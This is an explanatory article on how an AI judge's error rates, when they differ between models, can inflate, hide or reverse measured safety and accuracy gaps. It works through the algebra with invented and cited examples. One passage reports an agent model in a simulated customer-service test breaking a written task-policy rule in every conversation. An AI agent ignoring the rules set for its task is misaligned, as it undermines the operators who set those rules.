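# How AI-judge errors that differ between models can inflate, hide or reverse safety differences

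## What does a judged harm rate measure?

In a safety benchmark, testers send language models a set of risky prompts, such as requests for help with building a phishing website or hurting someone. They compare the models by harm rate, the percentage of responses that are harmful. Benchmarks produce more text than people can comfortably read, so testers often use a second AI system, the judge, to label each response harmful or harmless. The published harm rate is then the percentage of responses that the judge labelled harmful, which may differ from the true rate because judges make mistakes. If a judge makes different mistakes on one model's responses than on another's, the published gap between the two models combines any real difference in harm with a difference in judging.

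*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, run by the nonprofit MLCommons. A written assessment standard defines twelve categories of hazard and gives guidelines for deciding whether a response violates it. A set of prompts tests each category. An ensemble of language models fine-tuned for the job judges the responses, and people rate a small percentage of them to check the ensemble's accuracy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to test eight models whose weights anyone can download. Unsafe responses made up 11.08% of the answers to plain prompts and 18.65% when the prompts were rewritten as jailbreaks, which are worded to get round a model's safeguards. The models were the same in both conditions, so a harm rate depends on the prompts as well as the model.

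A judged harm rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or individual responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that drew 392 responses to each prompt and in effect scored the prompt as a success if any of them was harmful. Under that rule, a prompt with a 1% chance of eliciting harm on each try has about a 98% chance of scoring as a success. The harm rates below are calculated per response.

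### What makes a response truly harmful

A judge's errors are defined relative to the criterion that testers care about, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the "oracle" and distinguish from the judge that stands in for it. Where a regulation or company policy governs the behaviour, the oracle amounts to an expert's ruling on whether the response violates that policy. Testers want conclusions about the oracle's verdicts but collect the judge's. Jailbreak studies seldom write the criterion down, and without it a figure for judge accuracy has no clear meaning. The criterion must also be relevant to safety. If an undesirable response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a simple program could judge with perfect accuracy without measuring anything about safety.

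A "truly harmful" response is one that an expert, correctly applying a written standard, would rule harmful. Actual experts only approximate this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful check by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Five members of its red team (people who attack models to find their weaknesses) labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. They first labelled ten shared examples, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. The final instructions counted a response as a successful jailbreak only if it gave specific, usable help towards the attacker's actual goal. Opening with an apology or with "Sure, here's how" did not decide the label. A second person independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement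 expected by chance.

The first human labels and the automated judge disagreed on 84 of the 600 responses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing either earlier verdict and agreed with the judge on 18. This lowered the share of true jailbreaks that the judge appeared to miss from 28.5% to 23.6%, and the share of failed attempts that it appeared to flag wrongly from 2.9% to 2.3%, although the judge itself had not changed. Relabelling just the disagreements can only raise the judge's apparent accuracy, because any response that the judge and the first labeller both got wrong still counts as a correct judgment.

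Researchers use different reference standards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that annotators agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used two language models as reference raters and states that neither supplies ground truth. The algebra is the same in both cases. "True" means "according to the reference standard", so any errors in the standard carry over into the rates labelled "true".

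### The judge's two kinds of error

Suppose that experts label 1,000 responses from one model and a judge labels the same 1,000. The numbers here are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels harmful | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Judge labels harmless | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The terms for describing such tables come from medical statistics, where they are used to assess diagnostic tests. The judge's **sensitivity**, s, is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, here 160 of 200, or 0.80. Its **false-positive rate**, f, is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmful, here 80 of 800, or 0.10. Its **specificity** is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless, here 720 of 800, which equals 1 − f. **Youden's J** is s − f, here 0.70. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that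 flags every response as harmful has s = 1 and f = 1, so its J is 0. A judge that flags responses at random also has a J of 0. A negative J means that the judge flags harmless responses at a higher rate than harmful ones.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both shares of a column, so choosing which responses to label by the judge's verdict can distort estimates of them. A common design takes equal numbers of responses that the judge flagged and responses that it passed. With 100 of each from the table, the expected sample contains about 67 harmful responses among the flagged and 5 among the passed. The judge's sensitivity then appears to be 93% and its false-positive rate 26%, against true values of 80% and 10%. Researchers can correct this by weighting the flagged and passed responses back to their original proportions. Crayton makes the general point that accuracy figures depend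 on how researchers drew the audit sample.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Write p for a model's true harm rate and r for its observed harm rate, the share of its responses that the judge labels harmful. Flagged responses come from two places. A share p of all responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction s of those, which contributes s p. The remaining share, 1 − p, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of it, which contributes f (1 − p). Therefore

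r = s p + f (1 − p) = f + J p.

For the model in the table, p = 0.20 and r = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. The second form gives the same answer, 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.20. A model with a true harm rate of 20% gets a published rate of 24%, and a third of the responses behind the published figure are harmless. (Strictly, r is the rate that the judge would report over an endless supply of similar prompts. Any finite run scatters around it.)

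The second form is more useful because it shows that the judged rate is a straight line in p. The line rises with slope J from f, when no response is harmful, to s, when every response is. For this judge, those endpoints are 10% and 80%. The judged rate is correct only at p = f / (f + 1 − s), which is one third here. The judge overstates lower harm rates and understates higher ones. Lee and colleagues derive the same turning point for judges of answer accuracy.

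Most of the models that anyone wants to compare have low true harm rates, and at low rates false positives dominate the judged rate. A drug trial shows how large this effect can be. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which a questionnaire classified 14% of the men on placebo as having normal function. An earlier validation study had put the questionnaire's specificity at 0.88, which means a false-positive rate of 12%. From this, Cappelleri and Chambers estimated that only about 2% truly had normal function, so most of the apparent responders on placebo were misclassified.

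Apart from chance, an observed rate should lie between the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, so a rate outside that range is a warning. In the same trial, a looser criterion counted 76% of the treated men as responders, although its recorded sensitivity was only 74%. Correcting for the criterion's errors therefore gave an impossible estimate of minus 4.5 non-responders. Either chance had pushed the observed rate up, or a sensitivity measured in another group of patients did not apply to this one. Likewise, if a model scores 6% under a judge with a supposed false-positive rate of 10%, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, then the 10% figure is wrong for that model.

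That last possibility can arise even when the judge is working normally. The formula for r holds exactly for any judge and any model, provided that s and f are the judge's average rates on that model's responses to those prompts. These rates therefore depend on both the judge and the responses. For example, a judge might catch every harmful recipe written as a list but miss half of those embedded in a story. Its sensitivity would then depend on how often the model puts harmful recipes in stories.

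### Notation, and a trap in the literature

In comparisons of two models, a subscript marks the model for any quantity that may differ between them, as in p_A or s_B.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, B | the two models under comparison |
| p | true harm rate |
| r | observed harm rate, as judged |
| s | the judge's sensitivity |
| f | the judge's false-positive rate |
| J | Youden's J, equal to s − f |
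| d | true gap, p_A − p_B |
| D | observed gap, r_A − r_B |

"Positive" here always means harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same convention, and Crayton's positive class is also a bad outcome, an unsupported factual claim. Papers on answer accuracy usually do the reverse. Lee and colleagues call a correct answer positive, and Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on testing changes to AI products, does the same for a good-quality response. In such papers, "sensitivity" is the share of good responses that the judge passes, which is 1 − f in the notation above, and "specificity" is the share of bad responses that it catches, which is s. Schultzberg's example judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If "good" means "harmless", that judge has s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. Copying the two numbers without swapping them would wrongly give s = 0.90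 and f = 0.05.

This mistake is easy to miss because J is 0.85 either way. The gap between two models also changes sign, because the model with more good responses has fewer harmful ones. Greek letters can also cause confusion, since α is the true harm rate in Chouldechova and colleagues' formula and the false-positive rate in Crayton's.

### Two models and a judge with equal errors

Now let the judge have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate on both models. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification, and Cappelleri and Chambers spell out that it takes two separate equalities, one for sensitivity and one for specificity. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

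D = (f + J p_A) − (f + J p_B) = J (p_A − p_B) = J d.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one judged harm rate from the other cancels the false-positive floor, leaving the true gap multiplied by the slope. For example, the judge in the table reports 24% for model A, whose true harm rate is 20%, and 17% for model B, whose true rate is 10%. The true gap of 10 points becomes an observed gap of 7 (0.70 × 10).

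The judge has the same error rates on both models, but it overstates A's harm rate by 4 points and B's by 7, because B has more harmless responses for it to flag by mistake. The observed gap is therefore 3 points smaller than the true gap. Crayton points out that the same error rates raise the safer model's score more because the base rates differ.

Schultzberg calls this the benign case and notes that the observed effect keeps its sign as long as J is above zero. A whole leaderboard also keeps its order, because one rising line maps every model's true rate to its observed rate. If J is zero, the judge reports the same rate for every model, and if J is negative, it ranks them backwards. When J is above zero, the true gap is at least as large as the observed gap D, and anyone who knows J can recover the true gap on average by dividing D by J, the simplest correction formula.

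False positives, which occur at rate f, can shrink the ratio between two models' harm rates. Model A is twice as harmful as model B, but the judged rates of 24% and 17% make it look only 1.4 times as harmful. When Cappelleri and Chambers set specificity to 1 (no false positives), imperfect sensitivity shrank the difference between two rates but left their ratio unchanged. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, a true ratio of 2 came out as 1.88.

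Researchers assume equal error rates across models when they call a judged improvement conservative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests: standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and a staged alternative. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged every response. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a 200-response sample, and the researchers concluded that it tends to miss harm. Standard DPO produced more harmful responses, so they argue that the misses shrink the measured gap and that the reported improvement is, if anything, too small. In the notation above, s is below 1, f is close to zero, and D = J d is smaller than d.

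The algebra is right if the judge misses the same share of harmful responses under both training methods. Agreement of 93% across a sample that pools three models, three benchmarks and three training conditions does not establish that. If the staged method made a model's remaining harmful responses subtler, the judge would miss more of them, and part of the measured improvement would come from the judge's errors.

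## What does the observed gap contain when the judge errs differently on each model?

If a judge misses a larger share of model A's harmful responses than of model B's, its sensitivity is lower on model A. Its false-positive rate can also differ between the models. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, and Crayton traces the idea to a 1954 paper by the statistician Irwin Bross.

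In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) compare disease risk between groups using a separate sensitivity and specificity for each group. They treat using the same values for every group as a special case that researchers have to assume. Two language models can be compared the same way, with a separate sensitivity and specificity for each model.

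### Separating the true gap from the judge's errors

Each model now has its own line from true harm rate to observed harm rate:

r_A = f_A + J_A p_A

r_B = f_B + J_B p_B

Subtracting the second from the first gives

D = (f_A − f_B) + (J_A p_A − J_B p_B).

The second bracket is awkward because both factors change between the models. A rule that holds for any two products splits it:

J_A p_A − J_B p_B = (mean J)(p_A − p_B) + (mean p)(J_A − J_B),

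where each mean is the plain average of the values for A and B. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the rule, because the cross terms J_A p_B and J_B p_A cancel.

Since J is s − f, the difference J_A − J_B equals (s_A − s_B) − (f_A − f_B). The false-positive difference therefore appears twice in D, once in full and once multiplied by minus the mean harm rate. Collecting terms gives

D = (mean J) d + b, with

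b = (mean p)(s_A − s_B) + (1 − mean p)(f_A − f_B).

The first part is the true gap, shrunk by the judge's average J. The second part, b, is the error-difference term. It averages the difference in sensitivity and the difference in false-positive rate, weighted by the average shares of harmful and harmless responses, respectively. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, b is zero and D = J d. A positive b raises A's observed rate relative to B's by that many points, whichever model is really more harmful.

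In this invented example, model A and its judge come from the table of 1,000 responses above. The judge is more lenient with model B, missing more of its harmful responses and flagging fewer of its harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate, p | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, s | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate, f | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Observed harm rate, r | 24.0% | 12.4% |

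The observed gap of 11.6 points is the sum of three parts. The mean J is 0.67, so the true gap of 10 points contributes 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 points. The mean harm rate is 15%, so the sensitivity difference contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points and the false-positive difference contributes 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 points.

The published gap would be only 1.6 points larger than the true gap, because two distortions happen to partly offset each other. The judge's errors would shrink the true gap by 3.3 points, while its greater leniency towards B would add 4.9 points, more than two fifths of the published gap.

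Crayton's method for calculating the same distortion combines these two effects. For each model, it takes the judge's signed error, which is false positives minus misses as a share of all responses, or f (1 − p) − (1 − s) p. The observed gap minus the true gap is then A's signed error minus B's. In the example, the signed errors are 4.0 points for A and 2.4 for B, a difference of 1.6 points. This formula is simpler when only the total distortion is needed, while the version with b shows how much of the distortion would remain if the two models were equally harmful.

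Real judges can also get the right gap by accident. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges of answer accuracy. "Positive" there means correct, but the algebra is the same. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. A judge model read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice.

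On law questions, Gemma 3 was right 33.4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 30.8%, a true gap of 2.6 points. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 72.3% and 69.8% of their answers, roughly double the true scores but with almost the same gap, 2.5 points. Its J was only 0.14 on one model and 0.18 on the other, so the true gap can account for only about 0.4 of those 2.5 points. The rest came from chance and from differences in the judge's errors on the two models, and Fiedler attributes the match to coincidence.

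b can also be nonzero when J is the same for both models. If the judge flags both harmful and harmless responses from A 5 points more often than those from B, s and f rise together and J is unchanged, but b is 5 points at every harm rate. Fiedler recommends that testers report the difference in J between models, and describes a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for applying one model's judge error rates to another. This check would not detect a judge that is uniformly stricter with one model.

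### Taking one model as the reference

Averaging across both models treats them alike, which suits a leaderboard. A company testing a new version of its product may already know how well the judge performs on the old version, which makes the old version a natural starting point. Schultzberg's formula for this case takes the judge's J from the old version and the weights from the new one. The formula is written in terms of good quality, so it needs converting to harm. Let B be the old version and A the new one.

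| Schultzberg's quality terms | Harm terms |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of good responses that pass | 1 − f |
| Specificity: share of bad responses that fail | s |
| True pass rate of the new version | 1 − p_A |
| True gain in quality | −d |
| Observed gain in quality | −D |

Every term changes sign in the conversion, so the minus signs cancel and leave

D = J_B d + p_A (s_A − s_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B).

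Schultzberg's example uses the judge described earlier, with a sensitivity to good responses of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a J of 0.85. The new version's true pass rate is 65%, up 2.0 points from 63%. But the judge is 3 points less sensitive to good responses from the new version, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The true gain adds 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70 points to the observed change. The lost sensitivity applies to the 65% of responses that are good, so it subtracts 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points. The observed pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 points, even though the new version is better.

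In harm terms, the new version's true harm rate is 35%, down from 37%. The judge catches 95% of harmful responses from either version, but its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 13%. The observed harm rate therefore rises from 41.45% to 41.70%. Schultzberg calls the increase in false alarms about harm a loss of sensitivity.

Because b is a weighted average, it cannot exceed the larger of the two error differences. Schultzberg uses this to work out what a tester can infer without knowing exactly how the judge's errors changed. If the tester knows only that J is 0.85 on the old version and that neither error rate moved by more than 3 points, an observed change of −0.25 points is compatible with a true change in quality between −3.8 and +3.2 points. The tester therefore cannot tell whether quality rose or fell.

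The two formulas give the same D but divide it slightly differently. The symmetric version applies a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing death rates. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* uses it to divide a difference in overall survival into two parts. One comes from differences in survival at each age, weighted by the average age mix, and the other from differences in the age mix, weighted by average survival. For a judge, the age groups become two groups of responses, harmful and harmless, and survival becomes the rate at which the judge flags each group. The part due to different flagging rates is b, and the part due to a different mix is (mean J) d.

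Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that Kitagawa also had a version with three components. The third is an interaction, which arises when the mix and the rates both differ. For a judge, the interaction is d (J_A − J_B). In the example with observed rates of 24% and 12.4%, it is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 points. With B as the reference, the true gap contributes 6.4 points and the error term 5.2, because Schultzberg's formula includes the interaction in the error term. With A as the reference, the contributions are 7.0 and 4.6. The symmetric version splits the interaction equally, giving 6.7 and 4.9.

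These divisions are equally correct and rarely differ by much. In Schultzberg's example, the interaction is only 0.06 points. The symmetric version is convenient because swapping the labels A and B changes only the signs.

### A gap between two equally harmful models

When two models have the same true harm rate, d is zero, the first part of the formula vanishes and the whole observed gap is b. Suppose that both models give harmful responses 30% of the time and that the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both. Its sensitivity is 0.95 on model A and 0.70 on model B. Out of 1,000 responses from each model:

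| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful and flagged | 285 | 210 |
| Harmless but flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Observed harm rate | 32.0% | 24.5% |

The observed gap is 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 points. A table of results would show B as the safer model by a wide margin, although the two are equally harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such systems as differing only in how well the judge scores their outputs. Model A looks worse because the judge misses more of B's harmful responses, which are harder to recognise.

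This can happen even when the judge has no information about which model wrote a response and applies the same standard to both. The judge from earlier catches every harmful recipe written as a list and misses half of those embedded in a story. If 90% of A's harmful responses are lists, the judge's sensitivity on A is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. If only 40% of B's are lists, it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. The 7.5 points come from the difference in how often the two models write harmful responses as lists.

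Crayton describes a related mechanism in scoring systems that use fixed rules for clear cases and send ambiguous ones to an AI judge. A group's average error is then the average of each route's error, weighted by the share of responses that take that route. If one model writes more ambiguous responses, its average error can change even when neither route behaves differently. In Crayton's audit of 550 responses, which deliberately included many difficult ones, 48% went to the judge. F1, an accuracy score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.76 for responses scored by rules and 0.55 for those scored by the judge. The amount of error can therefore differ greatly between the two routes, but these figures do not show that the judge is worse than the rules, because the harder responses went to the judge by design.

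In a real example from Fiedler's mathematics questions, the true gap was almost zero. Gemma 3 answered 73.8% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 73.5%. Mistral Large, as judge, passed 77.6% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.2% of Qwen's, so Qwen appeared to lead by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 7.8). With Gemma 4 31B as judge, Qwen appeared to lead by 3.8 points, and that interval also excluded zero. Disputed reference labels can't explain the result, because an answer key determines which answers are correct.

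### How the harm rate weights the two errors

The judge's sensitivity matters only for harmful responses, and its false-positive rate only for harmless ones. A difference between models in sensitivity therefore affects the observed gap in proportion to the share of harmful responses, and a difference in false-positive rate in proportion to the share of harmless ones. This table shows how many points a 10-point difference in each rate adds to the observed gap.

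| Mean true harm rate | From a 10-point sensitivity difference | From a 10-point false-positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

When harm is rare, almost all of a difference in the judge's false-positive rates shows up in the observed gap, but very little of a difference in sensitivity does. Suppose two models are both harmful 1% of the time and the judge catches 80% of the harm from each, but its false-positive rate is 2% on one and 5% on the other. The observed rates are then 2.8% and 5.75%, so the second model looks about twice as harmful as the first. The gap of about 3 points is three times the true harm rate of either model. If the false-positive rates were equal but the judge caught 95% of the harm from one model and 70% from the other, the gap would be 0.25 points.

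Most published comparisons are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. If the true harm rates in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark are close to the judged rates of about 11% and 19%, a difference in false-positive rates changes the observed gap between four and eight times as much as a sensitivity difference of the same size. At these rates, testers who check a judge for bias between models should look first at harmless responses, such as refusals that quote the dangerous request or cautious answers on an alarming subject.

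Accuracy benchmarks usually have the opposite weighting, because correct answers, the positive class, are more common than wrong ones. In Fiedler's mathematics data, Mistral Large passed 88.7% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 94.7% of Qwen's, a 6-point difference against Gemma 3. It also passed 49.1% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 43.1% of Qwen's, a 6-point difference in Gemma 3's favour. Because about 74% of the answers were correct, the first difference lowers Gemma 3's score relative to Qwen's by about 4.4 points, while the second raises it by only about 1.6. With the tiny true gap included, the formula predicts that Qwen will lead by about 2.7 points. The observed lead was 4.6 points, but Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate third of the questions, and 2.7 is well inside the interval around the observed lead.

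The weights also mean that changing the prompts can change the size of a false gap. If the judge has sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.70 on two equally harmful models, and equal false-positive rates, their observed harm rates differ by 0.25 percentage points on prompts that elicit harm 1% of the time and by 7.5 points on prompts that elicit it 30% of the time. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same across prompts, but they may not, because harder prompts also change what the models write.

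A small gap in percentage points can be large in relative terms. Suppose a judge never flags a harmless response, which is close to what was assumed in the curriculum-learning comparison. Suppose also that 10% of responses are harmful under both training methods, but the judge catches 80% of the harmful responses under standard training and only 60% under the staged method. The observed rates are then 8% and 6%, and a paper could report this 2-point difference as a 25% reduction in harm. When the true rates are equal and there are no false positives, the ratio of the observed rates equals the ratio of the sensitivities, however rare the harm is.

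## When is a true gap inflated, hidden or reversed?

The observed gap D is (mean J) d + b, where d is the true gap, which is shrunk by the judge's average J, and b is the error-difference term. Depending on b, a published gap can be too small, too large, exactly right, zero or backwards. We label the more harmful model A, so d is above zero, and assume that the mean J is also above zero.

If b is zero, D equals (mean J) d, which is positive but smaller than d. As b falls below zero, D falls by the same amount, reaching zero when b = −(mean J) d. If b falls further, D becomes negative, and the more harmful model has the lower published rate.

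A positive b offsets the shrinkage. D equals d when b = (1 − mean J) d, and D exceeds the true gap when b is larger than that.

| Error-difference term b | Observed gap D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below −(mean J) d | Below zero | Reversed |
| Equal to −(mean J) d | Zero | Hidden |
| Between −(mean J) d and (1 − mean J) d | Between zero and d | Shrunk |
| Equal to (1 − mean J) d | Equal to d | Right, by cancellation |
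| Above (1 − mean J) d | Above d | Inflated |

The range of b that shrinks the gap without reversing it is exactly d wide, and the mean J determines where zero falls within that range. If the true gap is 10 points and the mean J is 0.8, the judge inflates the gap when b is above +2 points and reverses it when b is below −8. It therefore takes a much smaller b for an accurate judge to exaggerate a real difference than to reverse it. If the mean J is 0.2, the judge inflates the gap when b is above +8 and reverses it when b is below −2.

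Both boundaries are proportional to d, so small true gaps are easier to reverse. A given b reverses any true gap d smaller than −b / (mean J). Schultzberg derives the same condition with the old version's J in place of the mean. In Schultzberg's example, a true 2-point improvement looked like a decline, and any improvement below about 2.3 points (1.95 / 0.85) would also have looked like one.

### Six outcomes from one pair of models

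Suppose model A gives harmful responses 40% of the time and model B 30%, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both. The true gap is 10 points in every row of this table, and only the judge's sensitivity to each model's harmful responses changes.

| Sensitivity on A | Sensitivity on B | A's observed rate | B's observed rate | (Mean J) d | b | Observed gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
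| 0.95 | 0.70 | 41.0% | 24.5% | 7.75 | +8.75 | +16.5 | Inflated |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 39.0% | 29.0% | 8.25 | +1.75 | +10.0 | Right, by cancellation |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 41.0% | 32.0% | 9.00 | 0 | +9.0 | Slightly shrunk |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 37.0% | 32.0% | 8.50 | −3.50 | +5.0 | Halved |
| 0.725 | 0.95 | 32.0% | 32.0% | 7.875 | −7.875 | 0 | Hidden |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 31.0% | 32.0% | 7.75 | −8.75 | −1.0 | Reversed |

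The top and bottom rows use the same two sensitivities, swapped between the models. The true gap contributes 7.75 points to both rows, and the error term adds 8.75 points in one and subtracts 8.75 in the other. The same pair of models, scored by equally good judges, can therefore have a published lead of 16.5 points or a published deficit of 1 point.

In the reversed row, each model gives 1,000 responses. A produces 400 harmful ones, and the judge catches 280. B produces only 300, but the judge catches 285. False alarms add 30 to A's total and 35 to B's, so the judge flags 310 of A's responses and 320 of B's.

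The row with the correct gap shows that matching the true gap is weak evidence of a good comparison. The judge misses 10% of A's harmful responses and 15% of B's. False alarms nearly offset these misses, so each published rate is 1 point too low and the gap between them is correct. If the same judge compared these models on prompts that elicit harm more or less often, the gap would generally be wrong.

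When there are no false positives, the observed harm rates are s_A p_A and s_B p_B, so the gap disappears when s_A / s_B equals p_B / p_A and reverses when it is smaller. For true harm rates of 40% for A and 30% for B, the gap reverses if the judge's sensitivity on A is less than 0.75 times its sensitivity on B. The 5% false-positive rate in the table moves this threshold only slightly. With a sensitivity of 0.95 on B, the gap disappears when the sensitivity on A is 0.725, a ratio of 0.76.

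### Reversal when harm is rare

At low harm rates, a reversal usually comes from false positives. Suppose that A is harmful 3% of the time and B 1%, so A is three times as harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harm from each model, but it wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless responses and 4% of B's. Out of 10,000 responses from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 300 | 100 |
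| Harmful and flagged | 270 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 97 | 396 |
| Total flagged | 367 | 486 |
| Observed harm rate | 3.67% | 4.86% |

B now looks about a third more harmful than A. The true gap of 2 points contributes 0.875 × 2 = 1.75 points to the observed gap. The false-positive difference of 3 points, weighted by the 98% of responses that are harmless, subtracts 2.94, so the observed gap is −1.19 points.

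A much smaller false-positive difference would have been enough. If A's false-positive rate is 1%, the two models tie when B's reaches 2.8%, a difference of only 1.8 points. To produce the same tie through sensitivity alone, with both false-positive rates at 1%, the judge would have to catch 90% of B's harm and only 31% of A's. At the harm rates of 40% and 30% in the earlier example, hiding the gap takes a smaller sensitivity difference, 22.5 points, but a larger false-positive difference, about 13 points.

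A judge that makes such errors may still look accurate, since it labels more than 95% of the responses from both models correctly. Reading the flagged responses would expose the problem, because about 74% of those from A are truly harmful, compared with about 19% of those from B.

The same arithmetic applies to tests for uncommon diseases. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* reports simulations of diseases affecting 5% to 20% of a population, where a test's specificity mattered more than its sensitivity. In every scenario simulated in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a specificity of 0.99 made the vaccine look less effective than it was. The estimated odds ratio between vaccinated and unvaccinated people was 1.08 to 1.38 times its true value, and the largest errors also involved unequal sensitivities.

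### Measured cases

These outcomes also occur with real judges. On Fiedler's biology exam questions, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. But Gemma 3 trailed by 12.7 points when Mistral Large was the judge and by 11.5 when Gemma 4 31B was.

Mistral Large could hardly tell good biology answers from bad ones, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so Gemma 3's true lead could contribute only about 1.1 points to the observed gap. But the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Because about three quarters of the answers were correct, this difference lowered Gemma 3's score relative to Qwen's by about 18 points, and a small difference on wrong answers offset about one point of that. The formula predicts a deficit of 15.6 points, within the 95% interval around the observed deficit (7.9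 to 17.3 points).

On the engineering questions, one judge inflated the gap and the other measured it correctly. Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen was 1.2 points. Mistral Large measured a lead of 9.3 points, nearly eight times as much, because it passed 36% of Gemma 3's wrong answers but only 20% of Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B measured the lead at 1.2 points. Fiedler attributes this match to luck, because Gemma 4 31B underestimated both models by about the same amount.

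In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found a true gap that three judges inflated and a fourth reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted a set of simulated customer-service tasks four times, and an automatic check of the final database recorded whether each attempt succeeded. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Three judge models put the deficit at 11.3 to 21.1 points. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

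GPT-6 Sol's J on these conversations was only 0.11, so the true gap contributed about 1 point to the measured gap, and almost any error difference in GPT-4o's favour would have reversed the result. Li traces part of the error difference to a rule in the tasks' written policy that told agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check did not cover it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. Those rejections are errors under the definition of truth used here, although a company that cared about the rule might agree with the judge.

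GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges that identified the better agent, was hardly better at telling success from failure, with a J of 0.13. It scored Claude at least 11 points higher, but the true gap accounts for only about 1 of those points. It got the direction right mainly because it was more likely to mark Claude's failures as successes, and Claude happened to be the better agent.

Inflation also affects comparisons between prompts. In Crayton's study, models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received a follow-up message, such as one asking them to reconsider or one expressing confidence in their knowledge. The automatic scorer found that the confident message raised the share of unsupported claims by 9.3 points relative to a neutral one. On the same responses, the reference rater found a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero,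 and a second rater also found 2.3. The scorer was closer to the reference rater in the study's two other comparisons, with differences of 11.3 points against 7.0 and −16.3 against −16.7. It did not reverse the sign of any of the three differences.

Reversals are possible but not usual in these studies. In Li's main dataset, three judges compared 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, and each pair was also checked by running software tests. The judges got the direction wrong in 11 of the 60 comparisons. That count alone does not show that their errors differed between versions, because simulated judges that treated both versions alike reversed about a fifth of the comparisons by chance. Inflation was the clearer problem. The tests measured a 4-point improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, while all three judges put it between 10 and 16 points.

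### Two guarantees against reversal

Let m be the larger of the absolute differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate. The absolute value of the error term b is never more than m. Two guarantees follow, and both require the mean J to be above zero.

A reversal is impossible if m is smaller than (mean J) d, because the error term would have to fall below −(mean J) d to cause one, and it can be no lower than −m. In Li's form of this condition, which uses the old version's J, a reversal requires an error term larger than J times the true difference.

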